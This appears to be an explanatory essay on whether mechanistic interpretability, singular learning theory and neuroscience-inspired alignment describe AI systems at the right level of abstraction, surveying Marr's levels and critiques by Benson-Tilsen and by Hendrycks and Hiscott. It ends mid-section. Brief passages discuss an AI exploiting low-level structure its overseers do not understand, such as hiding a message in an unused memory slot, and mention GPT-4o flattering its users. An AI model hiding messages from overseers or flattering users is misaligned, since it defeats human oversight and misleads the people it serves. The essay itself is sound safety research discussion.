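# Do mechanistic interpretability, singular learning theory and neuroscience-inspired alignment study AI systems at the right level of abstraction?

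## What a level of abstraction is, and what the three research programmes study

Researchers in three AI safety programmes, mechanistic interpretability, singular learning theory and neuroscience-inspired alignment, study the inner workings of systems that learn and hope to help make powerful AI systems safe. Those in mechanistic interpretability look for the computations inside trained neural networks. Those in singular learning theory use a branch of mathematical statistics to study how training data shape a network. Those in neuroscience-inspired alignment study how brains learn and come to have motives, because they expect some future AI to learn in a similar way.

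The safety problem discussed here is mostly alignment. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what a person wants. Critics object that the things that matter most for alignment, such as goals, values and ways of thinking, are lost or distorted when a researcher describes a system in terms of its parts. They are objecting to the level of abstraction, meaning the vocabulary used to describe a system. A pocket calculator, for example, can be described as an arrangement of transistors, a machine that runs a sequence of program steps, or a machine that does arithmetic. All three descriptions are true, and the dispute is over which kind deserves the effort for AI systems.

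### Marr's three levels

The usual way to sort such descriptions comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four levels, which he later reduced to the three that people now cite. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these three to AI. The computational level concerns the problem that a system solves and what an ideal solution would be, but not how the system computes it. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and the procedure by which the system reaches or approximates that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical components that carry out the procedure.

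Marr's own illustration was a supermarket cash register. Say that a customer buys a roll for 27 pence and an apple for 15.

At the computational level, the register does addition, so it takes the pair (27, 15) to 42. Marr also wanted to explain at this level why the operation is addition and not some other one. His answer was that only addition meets a few ordinary expectations about bills. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and should add nothing to the price of the other goods. Multiplication fails this test because 27 times 0 is 0, which would make the roll free. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price.

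A description at the algorithmic level must include a notation for the numbers and a series of steps. To add 27 and 15 in decimal digits, the register can work from right to left: 7 and 5 make 12, so it writes 2 and carries 1; then 2, 1 and the carried 1 make 4, and the display shows 42. A machine that works in binary solves the same problem with different steps. It adds 11011 and 01111, carries a 1 out of all five columns, and gets 101010, which is 42 in binary.

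The implementation level is the physical system that does the addition, such as gears, transistors, or a child with a pencil who carries the 1 exactly as the decimal register does.

Different faults need explaining at different levels. If a register shows 32 for this sum, it has probably dropped the carry, and one can work that out without opening the case. If the display is blank, the repairer has to check the wiring. If the register adds refunds to the bill, somebody has misunderstood what it is supposed to compute. Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, because each leaves many options open at the level below. The same function can run on quite different mechanisms, a fact philosophers call multiple realizability.

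### Fixing and explaining

People often confuse two claims about how a lower level relates to a higher one. The first is that the lower level determines the higher. The wiring of the register and the state of every transistor determine the total, so the total cannot change unless something in the transistors changes. The second is that the lower level explains the higher, so anyone with the complete wiring diagram would understand from it what the machine is doing and why.

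A lower-level description can determine what happens at a higher level without explaining it. Marr's example was gas in a bottle. The motions of the molecules determine its temperature and pressure, yet nobody describes those effects by writing one equation per molecule. Physicists do connect the two descriptions by explaining pressure as the combined force of countless molecular impacts on the wall, but they already had the idea of pressure and so knew what they were trying to recover. Marr had met the same difficulty in his own work. He came to think that his theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, gave little help to someone who wanted to program a mechanical arm, even if the theory was correct.

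Critics of the three programmes and researchers within them can agree that a network's parts determine its behaviour and that a list of those parts is not yet an explanation. The open question is whether studying the parts carefully enough will lead to the explanation, as it did with gases, or whether the concepts it requires have to come from somewhere else first.

### What a neural network is made of

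A neural network is a long calculation whose details nobody wrote by hand. In a language model the input is text, which the software first cuts into tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. Each token then receives a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through many layers. Some layers mix information between tokens, so that "baseball" earlier in a sentence affects what the network does with "bat". The simplest kind of layer computes

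$$h = f(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ and $b$ are stored numbers, and $f$ is some simple function, for example one that replaces every negative number with zero.

The stored numbers are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the network runs. The numbers in $h$ are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Researchers with access to a model can read any weight or activation exactly and overwrite it, which neuroscientists cannot do with the equivalent parts of a brain.

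Training means adjusting the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model, the loss on one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training program works out which small change to each weight would lower the average loss, makes the change, and repeats this many times. Developers then usually train the model further, for example on human raters' judgements of its answers.

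Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that many different settings of the weights can achieve an equally low loss on the training data and still produce different behaviour on inputs unlike that data.

Marr's scheme fits all this only roughly. Keller and Eisenmann treat the computer chips as the physical substrate, whereas Ku and colleagues treat a language model's weights and units as its implementation. Marr's older list of four levels covered both, because it separated the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware that realises them.

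Keller and Eisenmann also observe that engineers understand the chips, know every matrix multiplication in the software, and chose the training objective, yet still fail to predict from these what a language model will be able to do. The engineers have a complete record of what determines the model's behaviour, but that record does not explain the behaviour.

Reasoning from the training objective can still predict a surprising amount about how a system behaves. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues describe how R. Thomas McCoy and co-workers tested this on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, by asking it to count the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. It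 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

McCoy's group derived the prediction without examining GPT-4's weights, and the derivation does not identify which steps inside GPT-4 produce the wrong count. It also reveals a difficulty with the computational level. A cash register has one problem to solve, but we can describe GPT-4 as either counting letters or continuing a text, and the two descriptions lead us to expect different mistakes.

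### The three programmes

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to explain how neural networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms. Researchers record a network's activations and weights and then intervene on them. A single neuron, one entry in the list $h$, may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars, so researchers look instead for features and circuits. Features are patterns in the activations (usually directions) that researchers take to stand for one concept each. Circuits are sets of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or replacing a part's output to see what changes. Hopes for the field's contribution to safety are high, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI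 company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that better interpretability could help set bounds on the range of errors a system might make.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's goal as finding algorithms and concepts that people can understand, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. This is Marr's algorithmic level, although the review doesn't call it that. Ku and colleagues instead place circuits and the field's main tools at the implementation level, and reserve the algorithmic level for what researchers can infer from behaviour, such as patterns of error. The two classifications conflict less than they seem to, because the first is based on what researchers want to find and the second on where they take their measurements. Much of the later disagreement comes from this difference, since a critic who looks only at the tools will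 think the field is confined to the implementation level.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory over more than two decades. It applies to models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Researchers who use it treat the loss as a landscape over all possible weights and measure its shape around the point where training ended, mainly with the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Developers align models largely by choosing what to train them on, so they influence the inside of the model only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hope to improve safety by working out which internal structure a given body of data will produce and how a model with that structure will behave in new settings, so that training can become an engineering process with a predictable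 product. They trace differences in how models generalise to differences in "internal algorithms and representations", which is again the vocabulary of Marr's algorithmic level, though they measure a property of the loss and the weights.

Neuroscience-inspired alignment has no comparable instrument. Its researchers, of whom Steven Byrnes is the best known, use neuroscientists' findings on the anatomy, activity and behaviour of animals and people to try to work out which learning procedures the brain runs and how innate drives turn into adult motives. If future AI systems learn in a broadly brain-like way, an account of how people come to care about one another might suggest how to build a machine that cares about people. The programme's questions are more about learning procedures than about the chemistry of nerve cells, so they also fit most naturally at Marr's algorithmic level.

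### Four meanings of "the right level"

If all three programmes can claim the same level, it may seem odd that anyone accuses them of working at the wrong one. Part of the reason is that "the right level" can mean at least four things:

1. A description at this level predicts what the system will do in situations where nobody has tested it.
2. It lets us change what the system does.
3. It carries over to other systems, including ones that do not exist yet.
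4. It lets us design a system with the properties we want.

A description can pass one of these tests and fail another. The letter-counting result predicts well and carries over to other systems, since McCoy's group found the same sensitivity in a range of language models. But it offers no way to change GPT-4's behaviour other than training it on different data. Marr was dissatisfied with the neuroscience of his day because it did not help with design. Physiologists had found cells that seemed to detect hands, but the discovery did not enable anyone to program a hand detector.

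The sides in this dispute often have different tests in mind. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), care about predicting and controlling behaviour, and they recommend the example of meteorologists, who do not track every molecule. Amodei's bounds on error are a form of prediction. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also want prediction in new settings, but as a means to design. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's dialogue *koan divining alien datastructures from ram activations* is about the concepts needed to understand any mind at all. One of its two speakers grants that a physics simulation could predict everything a calculator does without teaching whoever wrote it anything about addition, and someone who holds that view will give little weight to a successful prediction.

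Benson-Tilsen makes the broadest criticism. His doubts are about neuroscience and mechanistic interpretability, but they seem to extend to singular learning theory, which also starts from measurements on a finished system. He makes an exception for Byrnes, whose work he values. Hendrycks and Hiscott accept looking inside networks but object to neurons and circuits as the units of study, preferring patterns of activity spread across many neurons. The programmes' own researchers answer both criticisms, though they also disagree among themselves on some points. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, for example, cite the discovery of circuits as evidence that networks contain algorithms, but say nobody has yet worked out the mathematics that would connect such structure to how a model generalises.

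## The argument that all three describe minds in the wrong terms

Benson-Tilsen first set out his criticism in April 2024, in a dialogue about a computer that explorers find in the ruins of an alien civilisation. One speaker, Blue, thinks that anyone who wants to understand minds should start from data about brains. The other, Red, thinks that this is slow and roundabout. Benson-Tilsen was blunter in a later online exchange with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who has written a series of posts on singular learning theory.

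The exchange began as a disagreement about tone. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had called almost all work in the field worthless and named ILIAD, a conference that Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise, as one of the few exceptions. Gietelink Oldenziel was flattered but thought blanket dismissals were silly. Benson-Tilsen replied with a list of what he calls defeaters, problems that will make an alignment plan fail if nobody deals with them. One was that people in singular learning theory, interpretability and neuroscience study things at the wrong level of abstraction.

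### What a low-level description loses

Gietelink Oldenziel asked what this meant. The reply was that all three fields use a low-level ontology, or set of basic things to talk about, and that mental content can enter it only after being "homogenized, stripped of mental meaning, and encoded."

Benson-Tilsen did not explain the three terms separately, but each seems to name a different loss. Suppose one person fears rain tomorrow and another hopes for it. In ordinary mental terms, they have opposite attitudes to the same possibility, which explains why one moves a picnic indoors and the other leaves the garden hose in the shed. In a table of activations, a fear, a hope and the idea of rain would all be lists of numbers, so the table has one kind of entry where the mental vocabulary has several. Nothing in a number such as 0.83 shows that it relates to rain, either. A reader would need the scheme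 that connects the two, which the table does not include.

The objection seems to apply at least as well to singular learning theory. A local learning coefficient is a single number, and we can't tell from it alone what the network has learned.

Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a calculator, which can be explained in terms of transistors or in terms of arithmetic. Only the second explanation would teach much to someone who wants to learn about arithmetic. He thinks transistors are the right level for someone who wants to understand transistors, or some detail of how a machine carries out a sum, but he objects to people studying them in the hope of discovering addition.

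### The computer with no screen

The dialogue has a harder version of the same example. Red asks Blue to imagine having to find out how operating systems work by studying a computer, without being allowed to look at the screen, type anything or read the hard drive. All that Blue gets is noisy, occasional access to a shifting sample of locations in the computer's working memory. An operating system lets many programs take turns on one processor, gives each its own share of memory and controls who may use which device. Red doubts that anybody who watched the memory cells flicker would arrive at those ideas in a reasonable time. To bring the case closer to mechanistic interpretability, Red then offers complete access to the memory and the processor, and still expects Blue to struggle. (Neuroscientists have tried something like this in earnest, with a simulated microprocessor.)

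Red then swaps the operating system for something smaller, a hash table, which stores items so that a program can find any of them without searching through the rest. The program applies a fixed rule to each item's key to get the number of the slot where the item goes. To find the item later, it applies the rule to the key again and looks in that slot.

Say that a table has eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and that the keys are 3, 10, 14 and 21. One possible rule is "$k \bmod 8$", the remainder after dividing the key $k$ by 8. Another is "$(3k+1) \bmod 8$". For key 14, the first rule gives 6. The second gives 3, because 3 × 14 + 1 is 43, which leaves 3 when divided by 8. With all four keys in place, the memory looks like this:

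| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k \bmod 8$ | – | – | 10 | 3 | – | 21 | 14 | – |
| $(3k+1) \bmod 8$ | 21 | – | 3 | 14 | – | – | – | 10 |

Users cannot tell these two tables apart. With either one, the program finds that 14 is present and 15 is not, and each lookup checks only one slot. Yet no key sits in the same slot in both. An investigator who saw only the first table might conclude that slot 3 stands for the number 3, and would be wrong as soon as the program ran with the second rule. The same problem arises in real programs. Red mentions that the programming language Python can vary its rule from one run to the next, and that a computer will put the same table in a different region of memory each time.

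The number of slots also affects how the memory looks. With seven slots and the rule "$k \bmod 7$", keys 3 and 10 both go to slot 3, while 14 and 21 both go to slot 0. The program then needs a way to store keys that collide, such as a short list in each slot, which changes the memory further.

Red allows that an expert on hashing might sometimes work out what was going on. In the small example this is easy. An expert who saw only the second table might guess that the rule has the form $(ak+b) \bmod 8$. Key 3 is in slot 2 and key 10 is in slot 7, so

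$$3a + b \equiv 2, \qquad 10a + b \equiv 7 \pmod 8.$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $7a \equiv 5$, so $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, and the positions of 14 and 21 confirm it. The memory therefore contained everything the expert needed. Somebody who had never heard of a hash table would have had the same four numbers but no reason to try that equation. Benson-Tilsen thinks we are in that person's situation with minds, and that nobody yet has the concepts needed to describe their core structure.

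The analogy is needlessly harsh in two ways. Programmers choose hashing rules because they scatter keys evenly, so a hash table is close to the worst case for reading meaning from position. Nobody designs a neural network to scatter its contents, and only experiments can establish how far a trained network does so. The ban on using the machine is also artificial, as Red admits. Interpretability researchers can type anything into a model and watch the activations while it answers. They are more like someone who can ask the alien computer to look up 14 and see which slot the processor reads. After a few dozen requests, that person would notice that the machine goes straight to one slot for each request, which is most of the idea of a hash table. They would still have to recognise that this was a clever thing for a machine to do, which is the step Benson-Tilsen cares about.

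### Understanding as something more than prediction

Near the end of the dialogue, Red considers a computer search that produces a program for predicting the next state of the memory from the current one. Its owner might still have no idea what a hash table is. Red asks what such a person would be missing, and answers with some other things that understanding involves:

- rebuilding the thing from scratch, without the memory recordings;
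- applying the idea elsewhere, for example by inventing a different data structure or by recognising a hash table that works differently from the first one;
- talking to somebody else about it, so that a few paragraphs enable them to make the predictions too.

A predictor trained only on the first table above might fail all of these. It would probably even predict wrongly once the rule changed to $(3k+1) \bmod 8$, whereas a person who understood the first table would only need to be told the new rule. So Benson-Tilsen does value prediction, but he wants predictions that stay accurate when the mechanism changes, and he wants the ability to design as well. He has complained that some people he argues with deny that concepts are a useful notion, and prefer to talk about which tasks a system can perform and how fast benchmark scores are rising.

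Few sciences of complex systems would pass all of these tests. Physicians, for example, can predict and treat many diseases in organs that nobody could build. But the tests suit his purpose, because he wants to know how to build a mind that has particular values and keeps them. A researcher who wants a way to detect when a model lies could accept a theory that passes much weaker tests.

### Why he would start somewhere else

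Red allows that studying the data might eventually work. Someone who studied football with enough accuracy would eventually need quantum mechanics, but studying football would be a peculiar way to discover it. Red makes a similar point about Mercury, whose orbit departs slightly from what Newton's theory predicts. General relativity explains the departure, so a physicist can use the orbit to persuade others that the theory is right, but this doesn't show that studying the orbit was a good way to arrive at the theory.

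Blue suggests studying the alien computer by looking for correlations, simulating candidate algorithms and explaining a bit more of the data each time. Red thinks these methods wrongly discard any new idea that does not soon improve predictions of the memory, since an idea as unfamiliar as a hash table may not improve them for a long time. Michael Faraday could work from observation because magnets and currents gave him something "pretty close to the guts" of electromagnetism. The contents of a computer's memory are much further from the idea that organises them.

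The history of science only partly supports this. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses by studying another astronomer's records of their positions, before Isaac Newton developed his theory of gravity. Red could reply that positions in the sky, like Faraday's magnets, are close to the phenomenon. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on whether activations are more like planetary positions or hashed memory, and nobody can settle this by analogy.

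Red's alternative starts with a hint that people in the year 3000 will call the alien algorithm "J-trees". They will have invented it themselves, without decoding the alien machine, because J-trees are a good idea for anyone who works with computers (a "natural abstraction"). Red therefore advises someone stuck in front of the alien computer to leave it and program a computer of their own until it is very useful for some large enterprise, such as a business or a scientific project. This should lead them to the concepts they lack. The advice has to be more specific than "do hard things", which Red considers too vague to help much. But Red would count it as cheating to suggest a task that practically requires a hash table, such as applying a slow calculation to a long list full of duplicates.

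For minds, the corresponding advice is to think well about difficult things, observe one's own thinking, change it and see what happens. Red accepts the word "introspection" for this somewhat reluctantly, and stresses the changes because much in human minds is the same in everyone, and people rarely notice what never varies. Similarly, the purpose of a car part may be unclear until a mechanic replaces it with a different one. Red hopes for principles that explain what determines our values and how we go on caring about something after our basic picture of the world has changed. These principles would also have to hold for artificial minds.

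The dialogue gives the example of the old philosophical claim that space is necessarily infinite. The claim fails as physics, since modern theories allow a finite universe with no edge. But many people find it hard to picture such a universe without a larger space around it. Red suggests that this difficulty comes from extending our experience of moving around nearby, much as people get from counting to the idea of all the numbers. The claim is then evidence about how minds form concepts, and we can ask what this kind of extension consists of and where else it occurs.

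On this view, introspection should be faster because someone who examines a thought as a thought already has the distinctions the mind makes for its own use and doesn't need to decode them. Benson-Tilsen also thinks a description of a mind's current parts may not stay accurate. Posting as TsviBT, he argued that a highly capable mind must have a source of new knowledge, and that this source involves deep change. In the exchange, he listed instability under reflection as another defeater, separate from the one about levels.

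Blue finds a serious gap in the J-tree advice. Someone told to make a computer useful might run an automated search, such as gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, and get a program that works but that they don't understand. Red concedes this and says the advice assumes a person with enough taste to check whether their own concepts are good enough. This concession matters more than Red suggests, because companies build language models this way. Their engineers have made computers extremely useful to large enterprises and are still asking what goes on inside the models. Evidently, building useful things doesn't produce the missing concepts unless the builder already insists on having them.

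The proposal for minds has a further difficulty. Someone who works out an addition rule without studying the calculator can check it against the calculator's display. It is less clear how to check whether a principle drawn from introspection is true of a language model, which learned from text and has no human childhood or body. The principle would have to predict something about the model, and researchers would probably then want to look inside the model.

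### The argument from layers

A short forum post, probably by the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on concepts being missing. It uses three examples to argue that understanding a low layer of a system helps little with understanding the computation that interests us when several layers of abstraction separate the two.

The first is again the transistor. Engineers could rearrange a computer's transistors into a different machine that still runs the same programs. Understanding a program rarely requires thinking about logic gates, and often does not even require thinking about how the machine represents its data in bits.

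The second is the artificial neuron. A researcher can replace the simple function $f$ that each neuron applies, connect neurons at random, make some of them share weights, or swap small pieces of the network for another adjustable function. According to the post, the modified network should learn to do much the same thing as the original would have, if it can still learn. Such changes can affect which solutions training favours, but in the post's view the effect is usually small.

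The third is the brain. Neuroscientists' models predict the behaviour of single neurons and synapses well but explain little about how the brain as a whole works. The post suggests that the brain's high-level algorithms are probably easiest to understand without mentioning neurons.

The post then suggests that directions in the activations are probably also a poor vocabulary for understanding how people work, just as strings of bits are a poor vocabulary for understanding a program. If so, interpretability researchers moved up only one level of abstraction when they turned from single neurons to directions, and they are still far from the top.

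The second example is weaker evidence than it appears. It concerns changes that a researcher makes before training, and it suggests that the choice of parts has little influence on what the network learns. An interpretability researcher examines the network after training, when the weights contain whatever it has learned. A computer's transistors are the same whether it runs a game or a spreadsheet, so they reveal little about either. A network's weights differ depending on the skills it has learned, which makes them more like a program's machine code, which is hard to read but specific to that program.

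In another discussion, a critic argued by analogy that someone could catalogue every stone block, beam, hinge and piece of coloured glass in a cathedral and still not know how to get from those parts to the building. A defender of interpretability compared the field to astronomy before Newton, when careful and rather aimless observation laid the ground for later theories. Both comparisons fairly describe how little anyone knows, but they don't indicate how long it will take to get from the parts to an understanding of the whole.

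### How many layers there are

Garrett Baker hopes to use singular learning theory to decode human values, and someone in the discussion named his work as an example of describing minds in the wrong terms. Baker accepted that people could make this mistake but denied that he was making it. He counts seven layers of abstraction between transistors and the video game Tetris. By the same count, he wants to move up one layer, from a theory of how a model's structure, the geometry of its loss and its rewards shape the goals it learns, to a theory of values.

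Baker also used the number of layers to estimate how long a programme would take. About 50 years passed between Alan Turing's work on computation in the 1930s and the release of Tetris in the 1980s. Dividing by seven layers gives about seven years per layer, so a programme that had to cross all seven would take about 50 years, and one that had to cross a single layer about seven. He called the estimate crude, and added that moving between neighbouring layers near the top is much easier than linking the bottom to the top.

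His reply refutes a careless form of the argument, that every study of a lower level is equally hopeless. His count of the layers is much weaker. The layers between transistors and Tetris are countable because engineers built each one to be convenient for the people working on the next. Training does not guarantee layers like these, and nobody knows how many ideas lie between the shape of a loss landscape and a person's loyalty to a friend. A critic in the same discussion granted that learning theory might be useful, but saw a "large mysterious gap" between even a great theory of learning and a solution to alignment, and suspected something like the layers mistake in that gap. Baker's single step also starts from a theory that does not exist yet, which researchers would still have to develop from measurements of present networks.

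Another reply is that the higher-level description the critics want may not exist. One participant guessed that large networks have no good abstractions above directions and simple functions of directions, or at least only extremely leaky ones. An abstraction leaks when details that it ignores affect what happens. For example, describing the hash table with seven slots purely as a device for looking things up leaks a little. This description treats keys 3 and 10 alike, but they share a slot, so the program may need an extra comparison to find one of them, and only someone who knows about the slots can explain the delay. If every higher-level description of a network leaks badly, the critics are asking for a vocabulary that nobody can supply. But the same participant also thought it very hard to piece together an understanding of a network from directions, though directions might still help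 a great deal.

The critic answered that people already have good high-level descriptions of humans, animals, companies and markets, and can use them to predict and sometimes change what these will do. The critic would be shocked if a machine with general intelligence were an exception. The two had different standards in mind. The other person wanted a description that accurately predicts all of a system's behaviour, and agreed that we have nothing like that for humans either. The critic was happy to give up accuracy on familiar cases for better predictions about unfamiliar ones, above all about which new situations might be dangerous. The critic's standard seems more useful for safety. A bank manager who knows that a clerk has gambling debts can foresee a risk of theft without being able to predict most of what the clerk does.

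### Heredity and hidden freedom

One participant in the exchange with Benson-Tilsen brought up heredity. Children look roughly like combinations of their parents, and it isn't obvious whether the right level for explaining this is a theory of noses and eyebrows, the chemistry of genes, or an account of how the two are connected. Biologists learned a great deal about heredity by studying molecules, so the example counts against the view that low-level descriptions must leave out what matters.

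Benson-Tilsen was unsure the analogy was a good one, but he answered it by separating three problems in biology. He considers the discovery that genes largely determine a body's features very important, and he also counts as important the unfinished work on how cells read genes and switch them on and off. He thinks the questions about minds resemble a third problem, which biologists have not solved, of how a body part takes shape in development and evolution and what counts as a distinct part in the first place. For a mind, he wants to find fairly small structures that people could learn to understand and design, and that determine what the mind does "as we think of those effects", so a complete list of physical causes would not be enough.

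The history of genetics fits the participant's third option best. In the 1860s, Gregor Mendel worked out that peas inherit traits in discrete units by counting the offspring of crosses, without knowing the chemistry. Later biologists therefore knew to look for such units. When they found the molecule that carries them, it explained things that counting peas could not have, such as how cells copy the units and how copying errors arise. If minds are like this, Benson-Tilsen is right that some concepts have to come from a higher level of abstraction, but he is wrong if he thinks that lower-level work can wait until those concepts are complete.

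The same participant had a more practical worry that if people do not understand how low-level activity produces the behaviour and mental states they care about, an AI system that does understand it could exploit the difference without anyone anticipating it. The hash tables show how this might work. Slot 4 is empty under both of the eight-slot rules, so a program could hide a message there without disturbing any of the four stored keys. An overseer who knew everything about lookups but had never examined the slots would not find it.

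Benson-Tilsen replied that understanding the lower level would not stop such a system either, since it could always exploit something else, but that someone who understood its mental structure might be able to build one that did not want to exploit anything. He concluded that low-level knowledge is not sufficient for safety and probably not necessary. The claim that it is not sufficient is persuasive for a system far more capable than its overseers. But if the system is only somewhat more capable, or more capable only in some areas, searching the empty slots could well catch something, and nobody yet knows how to build a system that reliably lacks the desire to exploit them.

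### The missing alternative

Gietelink Oldenziel pressed Benson-Tilsen hardest on what he would do instead, and Benson-Tilsen answered "theory". Asked whether that meant a training technique, a set of design principles or a piece of mathematics, he said it could be all of them, because understanding comes first and people learn from it what to do. He also called the question a distraction, since someone can know that a plan will fail without knowing of one that will succeed, and he does not claim to know of one.

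This is logically correct. A doctor can see that a treatment doesn't work without having a cure. But people who call a level of abstraction wrong are normally comparing it with a better one. The calculator example is persuasive because everybody already knows arithmetic and can see what a description of the transistors leaves out. Nobody can make that comparison for minds yet. Gietelink Oldenziel had earlier quoted Adam Shai, who himself disagrees with much of mainstream alignment research, as saying that dissenters have to show their case or do better work, because turning an idea into an experiment or a model is one of the main ways to find out that one has fooled oneself. The danger of fooling oneself seems greatest for a method that relies on introspection.

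Gietelink Oldenziel also said that researchers in the three programmes understand the problem of levels very well and that many are thinking hard about it. Benson-Tilsen didn't believe him, because of his own conversations with many of them and the research they choose to do. Another participant said that a defeater is a problem somebody must solve before anyone can align a sufficiently powerful system, but that work that ignores it can still be useful because it might prevent earlier and smaller disasters.

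Benson-Tilsen conceded that seeking understanding first and uses later is normally a bad way to do science. He thinks it is more promising when there is a harsh deadline and the solution requires ideas about minds that nobody has had. But the deadline could equally be a reason to prefer methods that already produce results. Which is right depends on whether work at lower levels of abstraction can produce the missing ideas.

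## The argument for studying representations and traits instead of circuits

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more hopeful than Benson-Tilsen about what researchers can learn from a network's internals. In their AI Frontiers article, they propose starting with something people care about, such as honesty, and looking for the broad pattern of activity that goes with it.

### The case against starting from the parts

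Hendrycks and Hiscott consider neural networks complex systems, like the weather, living things and human minds. Such systems have a huge number of components with many weak connections between them, and properties that a handful of those components would lack. Psychologists, for example, rarely explain a person's actions by adding up every neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to follow the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at "the level of most invariances", where the same rules hold even as the underlying details change. They add that networks often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers.

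The weather example helps their case less than it seems to. Forecasters ignore molecules, but their computer models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between neighbouring boxes. These models still explain the weather through parts and their interactions, but the parts are much larger. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also think that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, and conclude that researchers should look for mechanisms.

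Hendrycks and Hiscott make a separate argument about size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep roughly a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte. An explanation short enough to keep in mind would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, somebody could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

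Much of a model's size exists to handle rare cases, and these are often the dangerous ones, but a summary can leave them out. Suppose a model refuses to help a poisoner in 9,999 out of 10,000 wordings of the request. The summary "the model refuses" is accurate for almost every wording, but it omits the one that would get the poisoner help.

The argument assumes that somebody has to take in the whole explanation at once. Nobody can do this with a computer program that has millions of lines either. To find a fault, an engineer reads an overview, picks the module that seems responsible, reads about that module and then opens a few dozen lines of code. Each step is small enough to understand. An explanation of a network could have similar layers, with the rare cases in the lower ones. It would still be hard to know where to look, since nobody would read every entry and the dangerous ones might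 not stand out in the overview. One defender of mechanistic interpretability guessed that a fifth of the circuits account for four-fifths of what a network does, and that deception needs so much coordination across the network that it would show up among those circuits. If that guess is wrong, people reading the explanation could still miss the dangerous rare cases.

They are also a problem for the alternative. A method that reduces a model's honesty to one number per word compresses far more than a circuit diagram does, and it can miss the same rare wording.

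Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that people often cannot explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over the next. Michael Polanyi, a scientist and philosopher, summed this up as "we know more than we can tell". If AI models are now about as complex as we are, it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of their reasoning. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that this reasoning has steps a person could follow. But drivers are a poor comparison, because they can't inspect their own neurons the way researchers can inspect a model's activations.

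In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the assumption, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an extracted explanation can fit the model well or badly in a well-defined sense.

### The record of earlier methods

Hendrycks and Hiscott think experience supports their view, and describe the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent". Their first example is feature visualisation, a 2015 technique that looks for the images that most activate a given neuron. Many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the network's decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.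 The maps therefore cannot have depended much on what the network had learned.

Research on language models produced similar disappointments. In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in a model called BERT and saw a clear theme, but it vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. Those components did the job less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind cut back its work on another tool, the sparse autoencoder.

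This list is partly unfair to mechanistic interpretability. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, treats saliency maps and feature visualisation as separate from mechanistic interpretability, so their failures are weak evidence against studying circuits. The Chinchilla result is more damaging, because it concerns a circuit in a large model and shows how narrow an explanation can be even after much work.

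Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on studying those. He concedes that interpretability has not yet done much for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. Potts doesn't know of any analysis of activations that helped either, so the episode doesn't favour Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative over circuits.

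### From contrasting prompts to a direction

That alternative is representation engineering. Zou and colleagues took the idea from a dispute in neuroscience, siding with those who explain thought by patterns of activity across populations of neurons rather than by the connections between individual neurons.

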